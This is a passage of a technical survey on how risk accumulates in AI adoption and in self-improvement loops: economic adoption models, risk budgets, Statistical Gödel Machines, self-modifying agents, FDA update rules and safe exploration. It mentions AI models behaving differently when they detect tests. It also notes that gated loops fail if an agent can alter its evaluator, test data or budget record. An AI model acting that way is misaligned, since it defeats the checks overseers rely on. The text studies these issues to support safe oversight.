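These results depend heavily on whose interests count. Bostrom considers only people alive today. Some readers on LessWrong objected that most people also care whether humanity continues, and others pointed out that he leaves out futures worse than death, such as permanent servitude. Bostrom replied that he was working out one moral perspective, not giving his overall view.

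Suppose humanity would otherwise survive, and we count future generations as 100,000 years of life for each person now alive, or 1,250 lifetimes of 80 years. A catastrophe would destroy those years as well, so the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 1,360/101,400, or 1.3%, even though the medical benefits are the same. Superintelligence might also protect future generations from other dangers, which would raise the limit again.

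### Two models of AI adoption

Economists also disagree about how fast society should adopt AI, as opposed to when to build it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, recommend slow adoption, while Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, finds that faster adoption is often better. Both models treat the harm as uncertain and allow for learning about it.

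In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, only some sectors can return to the old technology. They suggest the use of language models in secondary schools as an example of a step that may be impossible to reverse.

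In their numerical example, a sector should switch when

*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > *μλη* × [*Q*ₒ/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*δ* − 1)*Q*ₙ/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)]

The left side is the sector's immediate gain from using the new technology, of quality *Q*ₙ, instead of the old one, of quality *Q*ₒ. The right side is the expected permanent loss. Here *μ* is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, *λ* is the yearly rate of disaster if it is dangerous, and *η* is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The bracket is the sum of the lost output and the damage over all later years. In it, *δ* is the size of the damage, *ρ* is the discount rate, and the two *g*s are the growth rates.

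Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% probability of danger, *μ*. Each year without a disaster lowers *μ*, which falls to 8.4% after 20 years and 3.3% after 40. Sectors that would suffer the least damage switch first. The top row of the table is their example, and the other rows apply their formula with a smaller chance of being unable to switch back.

| Chance that a sector can't switch back | Full adoption if the new technology grows 2.6% a year | Full adoption if it grows 3.8% a year |
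|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 43 years | About 59 years |
| 5% | About 15 years | About 24 years |
| 0% | Immediately | Immediately |

All of the delay therefore comes from irreversibility. If every sector could switch back without loss, the right side of the condition would be zero, and each would adopt the new technology as soon as it produced more than the old one.

In this model, faster technological growth leads to slower adoption. The damage grows with the technology's abilities, so a faster-growing technology does more harm in a sector that can't abandon it. Waiting also sacrifices less, because most of the benefits lie far in the future. When the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

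Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger as time passes, however little they use the technology. Gans calls this lab learning and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which people discover harm only by using the technology. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering a real harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI.

Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, a harmful AI also does damage of 4, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile if the probability of harm is below 25%. If people learn by using AI and can abandon it after the first period, the limit rises to 39%, because harm seen in the first period can be avoided in the second. The next table applies Gans's model to two probabilities of harm, one on either side of 25%. In the lab cases, researchers have a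 50% chance of discovering a real harm before the second period.

| How people learn | Can they reverse adoption? | Best first-period adoption, 20% chance of harm | Best first-period adoption, 28% chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't | Either | 100% | 0% |
| By use | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| By use | No | 69% | 42% |
| In the lab | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| In the lab | No | 0% | 0% |

Acemoglu and Lensman's advice corresponds to the bottom row, where people should wait for laboratory results. If people can learn only through use, waiting brings no information, and some adoption is worthwhile even when it is irreversible and looks like a bad bet on its own. Reversibility strengthens the case for speed, but the two models lead to different advice mainly because information comes from a different source in each.

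Which assumption is better depends on the harm. Gans suggests that lab learning works when a product behaves in testing much as it will in use, as with many medicines and building materials. It works less well when the effects depend on how people respond, as with a new social media algorithm. AI models may also behave differently when they detect signs of a test, which is another reason to doubt laboratory results. But learning by doing works only if people notice the harm before it spreads too far, and the safety drift described in the previous section would have been easy to miss in ordinary use.

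The choice is also less stark if a small trial reveals most of what full adoption would. In Gans's model, a trial covering 1% of the economy has only a 1% chance of discovering a harm. In practice, a canary release to 5% of users exposes a common fault almost as surely as a full release. In an article for Project Syndicate, Gans recommended small experiments and efforts to make adoption more reversible. Acemoglu and Lensman also accept that learning from early use could justify trials in a few sectors. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose a two-stage rule in which a regulator first chooses between immediate release and a restricted trial, then uses the results to approve or withdraw the system.

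Leaving the decision to developers is also a problem because they bear only part of the damage. If a company would bear a tenth of a permanent loss of 1,000, its limit on *p* is 1.0%, while society's is 0.1%. Acemoglu and Lensman find that firms therefore adopt the technology too quickly. They consider taxes that make firms pay for the expected harm, and a temporary ban in the sectors where harm would be greatest.

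### When the loss is ruin

All of these limits are based on comparing averages. That is reasonable for someone who makes many similar decisions and can survive the losses, as Google can when it spreads failed releases over an error budget. It is less reasonable when there is a risk of ruin, a loss that ends the series of decisions. A bankrupt company can't recover its money on the next project, and even a small chance of ruin adds up over many rounds.

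Whether a loss counts as ruin depends on who suffers it. An improvement loop that destroys a company's only copy of its data may ruin the company, but society can absorb that loss because other companies continue. Society could not recover from human extinction. A 1% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 1% of people have the same expected number of deaths among those now alive, but only the first risks leaving no one to rebuild. A defender of expected value can reply that *L* was too small because it left out everything that extinction would prevent. That is fair, but the acceptable risk then depends on an estimate of the value of humanity's whole future.

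Many people would also refuse a gamble with a positive expected value. Bostrom gives the example of a coin flip that either doubles a person's remaining life or ends it immediately. The flip leaves average remaining life unchanged, and a small bonus for winning would make it favourable, but most people would probably still decline. Bostrom represents this by making the value of *T* years of life proportional to *T* to the power 1 − *γ*, where a higher *γ* means more aversion to risk. He uses a *γ* of 0.26, a figure from health economics. In his simplest case, this lowers the acceptable risk from 97% to 93%, and a *γ* of 0.5 would lower it to 83%.

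If *γ* reaches 1, immediate death becomes infinitely bad in this kind of formula, so no benefit can justify any added risk of it, including the risk of crossing a road to buy food.

A limit on how good life can become has a less extreme effect. If unlimited wealth could make life only 5% better, the highest acceptable risk of losing everything would be 0.05/1.05, or 4.8%. Acemoglu and Lensman describe a model by the economist Charles Jones in which AI speeds up growth but has a small chance of causing extinction. In that model, whether people should use AI depends crucially on how averse they are to risk and on whether the benefits of consumption have a limit.

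The probability *p* is also unknown. If a change offers a gain of 1 and risks a permanent loss of 1,000, it is worth adopting when the probability of loss is 0.05% but not when it is 0.2%, and hardly any test of an advanced AI system could distinguish the two. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* uses the distinction between known and unknown probabilities to argue for special precautions against the worst outcomes. The argument is strongest when those precautions impose little burden, because they are then worthwhile at any plausible probability.

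A common compromise is to set a ceiling on the probability of ruin and use expected value only to choose among the options below it. The ceiling is partly arbitrary, but it prevents a very large estimated benefit from justifying almost any risk. The ceiling has to apply to waiting as well as acting. If adopting a change carries a 1% chance of ruin and rejecting it carries a 2% chance, a ceiling of 0.1% excludes both, and the sensible choice is to adopt the change because that carries the lower risk.

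## How does a small permanent risk add up over many rounds?

A limit on the probability of ruin usually applies to a single decision. An improvement loop involves hundreds or thousands of decisions, so a risk that looks negligible in one round can make a permanent error almost certain over many rounds.

### Survival over a fixed number of rounds

Suppose each round has the same probability *p* of a permanent error, independently of the others. The chance of completing *n* rounds without one is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table shows this chance when *p* is 0.1%.

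| Rounds | Chance of no permanent error |
|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% |
| 100 | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% |

For a 95% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds without an irreversible error, the risk in each round, *p*, can be at most about 0.005%. A laboratory that relied only on its record would need about 58,000 similar changes without such an error to be 95% confident that its risk was this low, far more than the run contains.

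The chance of surviving many rounds depends heavily on whether the risks in different rounds are independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that every round carries a 0.2% risk and a 50% chance that no round carries any. The average risk per round is still 0.1%, but the chance of surviving 1,000 rounds is 57%, compared with 37% if the risks were independent, because in half of the cases there is no risk to accumulate. After 1,000 rounds without an error, the probability that the loop is safe rises from 50% to 88%.

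### Risks with a finite sum

Nobody runs a loop forever, but the endless case shows what open-ended improvement would require. If *p* stays the same, the chance of survival falls towards zero. A shrinking risk may not be enough either. If round *k* carries a risk of 1/(*k* + 1), the chance of surviving the first *n* rounds is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × *n*/(*n* + 1) = 1/(*n* + 1)

which also falls towards zero.

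The sum of the risks limits the chance of survival, meaning the chance of never making a permanent error. For any probability *p*, 1 − *p* is at most e^(−*p*), so the chance of surviving *n* independent risks is at most e^(−(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ)). This bound falls toward zero if the sum grows without limit, so an endless run of independent risks is survivable only if their sum is finite. The chance of at least one error is also never more than the sum of the separate chances, even if the rounds are not independent. If the risks of all future rounds add up to 5%, for example, the chance of survival is at least 95%.

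A risk budget is a limit on the total probability of a serious error over all rounds, which the operators divide among the rounds. If they don't know how many rounds there will be, they can give round *k* the share

δ/[*k*(*k* + 1)]

where δ is the whole budget. Since 1/[*k*(*k* + 1)] equals 1/*k* − 1/(*k* + 1), neighbouring terms cancel when the shares are added, and the first *n* rounds use δ × *n*/(*n* + 1). The total approaches δ and never exceeds it. With a budget of 5%, the first round may carry a risk of 2.5%, the tenth 0.045% and the thousandth 0.000005%. The first ten rounds use 91% of the budget. If the operators know that the loop will stop after 1,000 rounds, they can simply give each round 0.005%.

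### Systems that rewrite themselves

Researchers studying tiling agents used the same arithmetic to argue that rewrites must be very reliable. A tiling agent approves successors built much like itself, with the same goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff introduced the term in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). If such an agent rewrites itself a million times and the total risk has to stay below 1%, the average risk per rewrite must be below one in 100 million, which is far lower than ordinary testing can establish.

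Mathematical proof looks attractive because the remaining risk is mostly that the axioms or the proof checker are wrong. All the rewrites share that risk, so, like the shared risk in the example with two kinds of loop, it doesn't keep adding up with every round. But by Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system of the usual kind can't prove that everything it proves is true, so an agent can't approve a successor merely because the successor will act only on proofs in the same system. Giving each successor a slightly weaker system gets around this, but only for a limited number of generations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found better solutions for some simple settings and left the problem open for agents that reason with probabilities.

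Damage can also grow from one small mistake, without a long series of unlucky rounds. Tom Everitt and colleagues had shown in 2016 that a perfectly rational agent loses nothing by being able to rewrite itself, since it judges every rewrite by its present goals. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if the agent's choices fall slightly short of the best ones. Their agent can gain up to 1 unit of utility per step and discounts the future, so that each step counts for γ times as much as the one before, with γ below 1. At the start, its plan falls short of the best possible by at most ε. By step *t*, the worst possible loss from that point on is

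min(ε/γ^(*t* − 1), 1/(1 − γ))

The second term is the most the agent could ever gain, and the first comes from discounting. A loss of 1 at step *t* counts for only γ^(*t* − 1) at the start, so a rewrite that does great damage much later can look like a tiny mistake when the agent makes it.

If γ is 0.9, the agent can gain at most 10. Suppose ε is 0.1, which is 1% of that maximum. The possible loss is then 0.26 at step 10 and 2.1 at step 30, and it reaches the full 10 by step 45.

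Tětek and colleagues found that the loss does not grow this way in agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong goals or beliefs, because these agents never prefer a successor that is worse by their own standards. If such an agent misjudges the utility of each step by up to 0.01, it loses at most 0.2 of the possible 10, however long it runs.

These are worst cases, and real agents may do much better. The model also lets the agent rewrite any part of itself at any time and gives people no way to correct it, and the results depend heavily on that second assumption. Tětek and colleagues also prove that returning to the original policy loses at most ε, as long as that policy is still within ε of the best available. Returning may also recover far more than ε, so large losses last in this model only because nobody restores the original policy.

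### Statistical Gödel Machines

For most changes to an AI system, a laboratory has test results and no proof. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, show how to apply a risk budget to such results. Their system replaces the proof that the original Gödel machine requires with a statistical test. The text they revised in 2026 describes these steps:

1. The agent proposes changes and can screen them on development data, which it may reuse.
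2. It selects one candidate. The system freezes the candidate, the current version, the score and the statistical test.
3. The system numbers the attempt and reserves a share of the risk budget, αₖ, before any results come in.
4. It compares the two versions on freshly drawn test questions and adopts the candidate only if the candidate passes at level αₖ. Otherwise it keeps the current version.
5. It records the share as spent, even if the attempt failed or broke off, and the agent continues from whichever version the system kept.

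Freezing the candidate before testing it on fresh questions keeps the agent from picking whichever version happens to do well on them. The candidate's share of the risk budget must also be reserved before the test, so that the agent can't allow more risk for a result that looks promising. Restarting the program must not reset the count, or the loop could use the same budget twice.

One of the tests works like a series of bets. The system starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets a fifth of its money on the candidate at each question. It wins if only the candidate answers correctly, loses if only the current version does, and breaks even otherwise. If the candidate is no better than the current version, the money does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/αₖ units is at most αₖ. With a budget of 5% and the schedule above, the money must reach 40 units for the first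 attempt to pass, 2,200 for the tenth and about 20 million for the thousandth.

A candidate can reach those thresholds with fairly few wins, because its winnings multiply from one bet to the next. If it won every bet, it would need 21 wins on the first attempt, 43 on the tenth and 93 on the thousandth. Passing is harder when improvements are small and the number of questions is limited. Wu and colleagues calculated the chance that a candidate with an average advantage of 0.10 per question passes within 512 questions. It was 28.7% at a constant level of 5%, but 4.6% at the level the schedule sets for the tenth attempt. At that level, no test limited to 512 questions could have passed the candidate more than 14.6% of the time.

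If the tests are valid, the chance of adopting even one change that brings no improvement is at most δ over any number of rounds, however cleverly the agent adapts its proposals. This holds only if the agent cannot change the evaluator, the fresh data or the record of how much of δ has been used. The guarantee covers only the average score, so a change that raises the average can pass and still cause a rare disaster.

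### What the budget bought in experiments

Wu and colleagues tested the method on a program that estimates integrals, which are areas under curves. The loop could choose among seven settings for how finely the program divides each curve, and the score was the share of 36 problems it solved accurately enough. They compared four rules in 2,000 simulated runs of 40 rounds. One rule, screening alone, adopts any change that does better on eight sampled problems. Another, per-test confirmation, adds a test on fresh samples at a constant level of 5%, with no budget for the whole run.

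| Rule | Runs with a bad adoption | Final score | Evaluations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening alone | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Per-test confirmation | None | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | None | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | None | 47.2% | 0 |

The certificates eliminated the bad adoptions but took about 8.9 times as many evaluations. Seeing no bad adoptions in 2,000 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.2%. Per-test confirmation did just as well with slightly fewer evaluations, so the improvement came from testing on fresh data, and the budget had no visible benefit. Screening's errors also did little damage here, since it finished less than 2 points behind. When Wu and colleagues required more accurate answers, screening made no errors and reached the same final score as the two rules that test on fresh samples.

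The budget did reduce bad adoptions in a second set of simulations, which included many changes with no effect. Per-test confirmation adopted at least one bad change in 3.4% to 4.0% of runs, compared with 0.15% to 0.20% for the Statistical Gödel Machine. Nearly all of the difference came from changes that did nothing, and harmful adoptions were very rare under both rules. But the budget also reduced useful adoptions. In a setting where the best available changes were small, the Statistical Gödel Machine adopted 0.32 useful changes per run, compared with 1.30 for per-test confirmation. If a useless edit does no lasting harm, avoiding it isn't worth losing three quarters of the improvements.

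Wu and colleagues also ran the full procedure on a real image-recognition model, though for only two attempts. In the first, a lower learning rate raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points on 25,000 fresh draws, and the system adopted the new model. The second candidate was 0.43 points more accurate than the current model on the development images. But on the fresh draws, there were 401 cases where only the candidate was right and 405 where only the current model was, so the system kept the current model. In a later check on 12,804 other images, the two models' accuracy differed by no more than 0.04 points.

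### Protecting what already works

An agent's average score can rise even when it starts to fail tasks it used to handle. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for agents that rewrite their harness, meaning the prompts, tools and code around a fixed language model. Its framework, which Wu and colleagues call Safe Harness, mainly requires that a change bring a large enough gain on tasks the agent had failed and alter performance on the other tasks by no more than a set amount.

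Suppose an agent fails 40% of its tasks, and the rule allows an average change of 5 percentage points on the remaining 60%. If all of that change were for the worse, the overall score would fall by 3 points. The gains on failed tasks must therefore raise the overall score by more than 3 points plus an allowance for measurement error.

Cai and colleagues also divide an error budget among the rounds of a finite run. They prove that, with high probability, the total improvement is at least the sum of the gains guaranteed at each adoption. A Statistical Gödel Machine guarantees only that each adopted change is an improvement, however slight.

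The extra protection can stop progress early. In the example, once the agent fails fewer than about 4.8% of its tasks, the rule can't approve any change, because even fixing every failure would gain less than the possible loss the rule allows for elsewhere. Cai and colleagues offer a second rule that measures each candidate's actual losses and can still approve changes past this point. They also prove that, in the worst case, confirming smaller gains takes more test runs.

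Their experiment with data-science programming tasks suggests that a lack of evidence can limit a self-improvement loop well before a lack of good candidates does. Three methods generated 288 candidates. In repeated tests on separate tasks, between 26% and 39% of each method's candidates appeared to meet the target, but only two of the 288 had passed the original gate, which used 48 tasks. For one of the rejected candidates, the later tests supported a gain of at least 5.6 points. At the gate, its estimated contribution on failed tasks had been 14.6 points, but the lower confidence bound was 3.8 and the rule required 5.

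In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) builds a fixed error budget into a complete coding agent. On 52 real software bugs, the agent's added search and repair methods raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another. The underlying model stays frozen, so the gates can only select among what the model can already do.

### Can a loop keep improving on a finite budget?

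Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues that with most kinds of gate, a finite risk budget eventually brings improvement to a halt. Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts the change in round *n* if it is unsafe, and let TPRₙ, the true positive rate, be the chance that it accepts the change if it is safe. Scrivens sets two conditions for lasting safe improvement:

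Σδₙ < ∞ and ΣTPRₙ = ∞

The first condition is that the risks from all rounds add up to a finite total, which leaves some chance of never accepting an unsafe change. The second is that the expected number of accepted improvements has no upper limit if safe changes keep arriving.

The two conflict if the gate classifies changes by measurements on which safe and unsafe changes overlap. Any set of measurements that safe changes can produce will then sometimes come from unsafe ones too. To let through fewer unsafe changes, the gate has to accept a smaller set, and it loses safe changes along with them. Using Hölder's inequality, a standard result about integrals, Scrivens shows that

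TPRₙ ≤ *C* × δₙ^β

where *C* and β depend on the overlap and β is between 0 and 1. Suppose δₙ is 1/*n*² and β is 3/4. Then TPRₙ is at most *C*/*n*^1.5, and the sum of these limits is finite as well. The expected number of accepted improvements therefore has a ceiling, however long the loop runs.

The proof covers risks that shrink like a power of *n*. Some schedules with a finite sum shrink more slowly, such as 1/(*n* ln² *n*), and might satisfy both conditions, so Scrivens also derives a ceiling for finite runs that applies to any schedule. In the main example, the gate gives each change a score. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0 for unsafe changes and 1 for safe ones. A total risk budget of 1 is spread evenly over a million rounds, so an unsafe change may pass with a probability of one in a million. That puts the passing score at 4.753. To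 pass, a safe change must score at least 3.753 standard deviations above its average, which has a probability of about 0.000087. Even if all million changes were safe, the gate would accept about 87 of them.

A budget of 1 is also lenient. If every change were unsafe, the gate would accept one on average, with a 63% chance of accepting at least one. The table applies Scrivens's formula to a stricter budget and to gates that better separate safe from unsafe changes.

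| Distance between the average scores | Safe changes accepted, budget of 1 | Safe changes accepted, budget of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 8 |
| 2 | About 3,000 | About 440 |
| 3 | About 40,000 | About 10,000 |
| 5 | About 600,000 | About 370,000 |

The distance between the averages matters more than the budget, and Scrivens holds that distance fixed. If a gate averages several independent measurements of equal quality, the distance grows with the square root of their number. Raising it from 1 to 5 takes 25 times as many measurements per change, which may take a lot of resources but is mathematically possible. Wu and colleagues prove a related result, that a loop with a finite budget and a fixed cap on evidence per attempt eventually stops adopting changes. They note that this need not hold if the amount of evidence can increase.

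More measurements help only if they relate to what makes a change unsafe. A thousand extra questions that all miss the same fault do not change the distance. Scrivens reports distances of only 0.06 to 0.09 in three physical systems, which would make the ceiling very low.

A sound verifier is an exception to the ceiling. It accepts a change only when it can prove the change safe, so δₙ is zero, and accepted improvements can accumulate without using any of the budget. Suppose a robot's controller always keeps the robot at least 10 centimetres from any obstacle, and an engineer can prove that each unit of change in the controller's settings moves the robot's path by at most 5 centimetres. Any change smaller than two units is then safe, and checking its size takes almost no time.

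Scrivens tried a version of this on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. All 50 sampled changes inside the permitted region met the safety condition, but that condition required only that a measure of the model's prediction error not double. Scrivens also estimated the crucial limit from samples, so the risk is zero only if that estimate is right. The permitted region surrounds the original model, and a loop has to verify a new starting point to move further away. Scrivens compares 87 acceptances for a classifier with about 500,000 for a verifier, but these figures count only how many changes pass, and half a million small adjustments within one region might add up to very little.

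The theorems also assume that changes vary continuously, as a model's weights do. Code edits are discrete, so the theorems as stated don't cover many of the loops described in this report. An ordinary classifier may also be enough if engineers can restrict the proposals in advance so that safe and unsafe ones no longer overlap.

### Medical software and budgets that refill

Wu and colleagues name earlier work on medical software as a main predecessor of their method. That work started from a problem in how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulated medical AI. The agency had normally required makers to lock their algorithms before sale, although software can be updated quickly. In a 2019 discussion paper, it proposed letting makers describe in advance the changes they intended and how they would check them, but it did not specify how the checks should work.

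*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019; journal version 2021) examines how repeated updates could make medical software worse. A regulator may accept an update that is slightly worse on one measure if it is better on another. If each update only has to match the version just before it, the small losses can add up. Drug researchers call this bio-creep.

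Feng and colleagues simulated updates to software that distinguishes ill patients from healthy ones. Every proposed update changed both the share of ill patients detected and the share of healthy patients cleared, lowering one by 2.5 percentage points and raising the other by 1.25. The updates alternated which measure they lowered, so each pair left both 1.25 points lower. A policy that compared updates only with the latest version let both measures fall from about 79% to 72%. When each update had to be acceptable against every version approved so far, both stayed near 78%. Old checkpoints are therefore useful for comparison even if nobody restores them.

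Feng and colleagues also limit the expected number of bad approvals, but only within a moving window of recent rounds. Each test uses part of the maker's budget, which the maker gets back once the test leaves the window. If the window were endless, the maker would never get any budget back, and approvals would become very rare. Their simulations used a window of 15 rounds and a budget of 0.2, which would permit about 20 bad approvals over 1,500 rounds. They propose a looser rule for software that should improve on average but may occasionally get worse. Under this rule, a maker also gains budget by showing that a new version is better than the last proven benchmark.

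These guarantees weaken when the patients change. In a simulation where the ranking of versions kept shifting, the window policy finished at about 63% on both measures, compared with 77% for software that was never updated. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), looks for approval rules that still control errors under such shifts. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic policy.

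The FDA has since turned its proposal into policy, using what it calls predetermined change control plans. It announced final guidance in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and the National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) dates the current version to August 2025. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a maker with an authorised plan can make the changes it covers without a new application for each, but some other changes still require one. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release.

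### When people can undo false acceptances

A budget that refills lets the total number of errors grow without limit. If the errors are permanent, disaster eventually becomes certain, but such a budget can be reasonable when people can undo the errors. Let *p*ₖ be the chance of a false acceptance in round *k*, and let *s*ₖ be the share of those errors that people fail to undo before the damage becomes permanent. The permanent risk in that round is *p*ₖ*s*ₖ. For an endless run to avoid certain disaster, the sum of *p*ₖ*s*ₖ must be finite, but the sum of *p*ₖ can be infinite.

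Suppose a self-improvement loop makes a false acceptance in 5% of rounds, and each takes an hour to undo. Over 1,000 rounds it loses about 50 hours, which is tolerable if the good changes are worth more than the lost time. If one in 1,000 of these errors can't be undone, the risk of a permanent error is 0.005% per round. The chance of avoiding one is then 95% over 1,000 rounds and 61% over 10,000. Rollback lets the loop run safely for much longer, but the chance of avoiding a permanent error still falls as rounds accumulate. To keep it from approaching zero, either the rate of false acceptances or the share that can't be undone would have to keep shrinking.

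A hospital can reinstall last month's software in minutes, but a patient whose stroke went undetected because of a bad update may never recover. The risk of such permanent harm should count toward a single limit that covers all updates and is never reset.

The operators of a loop can test most edits less strictly if they count only irreversible steps against the budget for permanent risk. Suppose a loop makes 1,000 edits to a private script and releases ten versions to outsiders. If every edit counted as permanent, a 5% budget would allow each a risk of 0.005%. If only the releases count, each can carry a risk of 0.5%, and the edits in between need only an ordinary test and a checkpoint. The check before each release must then cover all the accumulated changes, because it would otherwise miss a harmful edit that had passed the looser test.

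## Can an agent learn without entering a state it cannot leave?

A risk budget is useful only if someone can estimate the risk of a step before the agent takes it. An agent in unfamiliar surroundings may have to try actions to find out what they do. Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn this way. At each step, the agent observes its situation, called the state, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. It gradually changes its rule for choosing actions, called the policy, to get more reward over time.

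### Two doors

Suppose an agent stands in front of two doors. One leads to a room where it earns 1 unit of reward at every step, and the other leads to a machine that destroys it, so it never earns anything again. The doors look alike, and the agent has learned nothing that would help it tell them apart. The second door leads to a trap, which is a state from which an agent can never recover the value it could have had.

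*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a similar example to show that no learning method can guarantee good results here. Researchers usually judge a learner by its regret, the difference between the reward it earns and the reward the best policy would have earned. A good learner's regret per step falls towards zero as the run gets longer. Over 1,000 steps, the wrong door leads to a regret of 1,000. An agent that always opens the left door has no regret if that door is safe and a regret of 1,000 if it isn't. Tossing a coin gives an average regret of 500 whichever door is safe, and no rule has a lower average in its worse case. An agent that stays outside survives but earns nothing, so its regret is also 1,000. A longer run doesn't help, because the agent gets its first useful evidence only after it has opened a door.

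Most theoretical guarantees avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake. Some assume that every state can be reached from every other, a property called ergodicity, so a wrong choice would delay the agent but not trap it. Others assume that someone regularly returns the agent to its starting point, as a checkpoint does for an improvement loop that edits a private script. A third approach compares the agent only with the best it could still do from its present state. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent in a trap then counts as a success, because no action there is better than any other. In the simplest setting, according to *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), actions have no permanent effect, which is close to what AI safety researchers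 call the low-stakes condition.

An agent can safely try everything and keep what works if one of these assumptions holds. Otherwise, Kosoy notes, an agent that explores at random eventually enters every trap it encounters.

### Agents that try everything

Exploration can be fatal even for agents that meet the most lenient of these standards. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied agents whose expected reward eventually approaches the best still available to them, in every environment that a computer could simulate. They proved that such an agent is certain, in the long run, to be destroyed or incapacitated, where an incapacitated agent is one that no longer has any recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. Incapacitation in this sense would be harmless for a chess program, but an agent in the real world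 would have to lose most of its abilities before it could no longer harm itself. The proof assumes that the agent never settles into near-maximal reward forever.

Suppose the agent has pressed a button 100 times without benefit. Its experience is still consistent with a world in which the 101st press brings maximal reward forever. To do well in that world too, it has to press the button again, and the same reasoning applies after every further press. The agent therefore keeps retrying every course of action forever. If every press carries the same small risk of destroying the agent, one of them eventually will.

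The theorem doesn't give a time for the disaster, and it no longer applies to an agent that gives up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent that chooses actions by their expected reward. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another has a 50% chance of never giving any reward; otherwise, it gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. Each step's reward counts for 90% as much as the previous step's. Trying the second action once at the start raises the agent's expected average reward from 0.5 to about 0.59. After a failed attempt at step 100, the chance that the action will ever give a reward is only about 1%, so the agent does better to stop trying, even though it will miss the rewards if they would have begun at step 200. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, and give the example of one of them who wondered as a child whether he could fly if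 he jumped from high enough, but never tried it.

### Staying within reach of home

An agent that knows something about its surroundings can limit itself to places it can probably return from. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) compare this to a beginner who at first flies a model helicopter low enough to land it safely by switching it off. Their method accepts a plan only if an agent recalled at an unknown moment could get home with at least a chosen probability δ.

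An agent can know that a safe way back exists without knowing which way it is. Suppose the way back is either up or left, with equal probability, and the agent gets only one try. It then has only a 50% chance of returning. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require a single return plan that works with probability at least δ across all the maps the agent considers possible. Deciding whether such a plan exists is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for every large problem. They instead use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly, but it makes the agent miss some safe routes.

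They tested the method on a simulated Mars rover, which explored an area of 2 by 1 kilometres for 15,000 steps. The rover could drive down steep slopes but climb only gentle ones, so it could get stuck in a crater. The table shows how much each rule reduced uncertainty about the terrain.

| Required chance of being able to return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
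| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

Without a safety requirement, the rover soon got stuck in a crater and learned little more. A strict requirement more than doubled what it learned. A looser one increased this further but allowed a 30% chance of losing the rover, which few mission planners would accept. Because the rover replans after each step, even a 2% risk per plan could add up over a long mission.

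The method depends on what the agent knows in advance. The rover started with a height map made from orbit, so it could estimate a slope before driving onto it. When the planner used only the average of the possible maps and ignored how uncertain the map was, the rover did as badly as it did with no safety requirement. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes a later method that starts from places already known to be safe and gives similar guarantees with less computation.

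### Learning the way back

An agent without a map can learn to undo its actions while it learns the task. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies together. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy tries to return the robot to its starting state. The reset policy also learns to estimate how well it could do this after each possible action. If the estimate for the forward policy's next action is too low, the program blocks that action and lets the reset policy take over. A person has to step in only when the reset policy repeatedly fails.

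In a simulated task where a robot pushed a puck that could slide out of reach, this method eventually matched ordinary training while needing half as many manual resets. When a simulated robot practised running on a cliff, the method needed about a tenth as many resets as ordinary training and achieved a better final result. More caution usually meant fewer manual resets, but in a small grid world, some very cautious versions stopped exploring and never solved the task.

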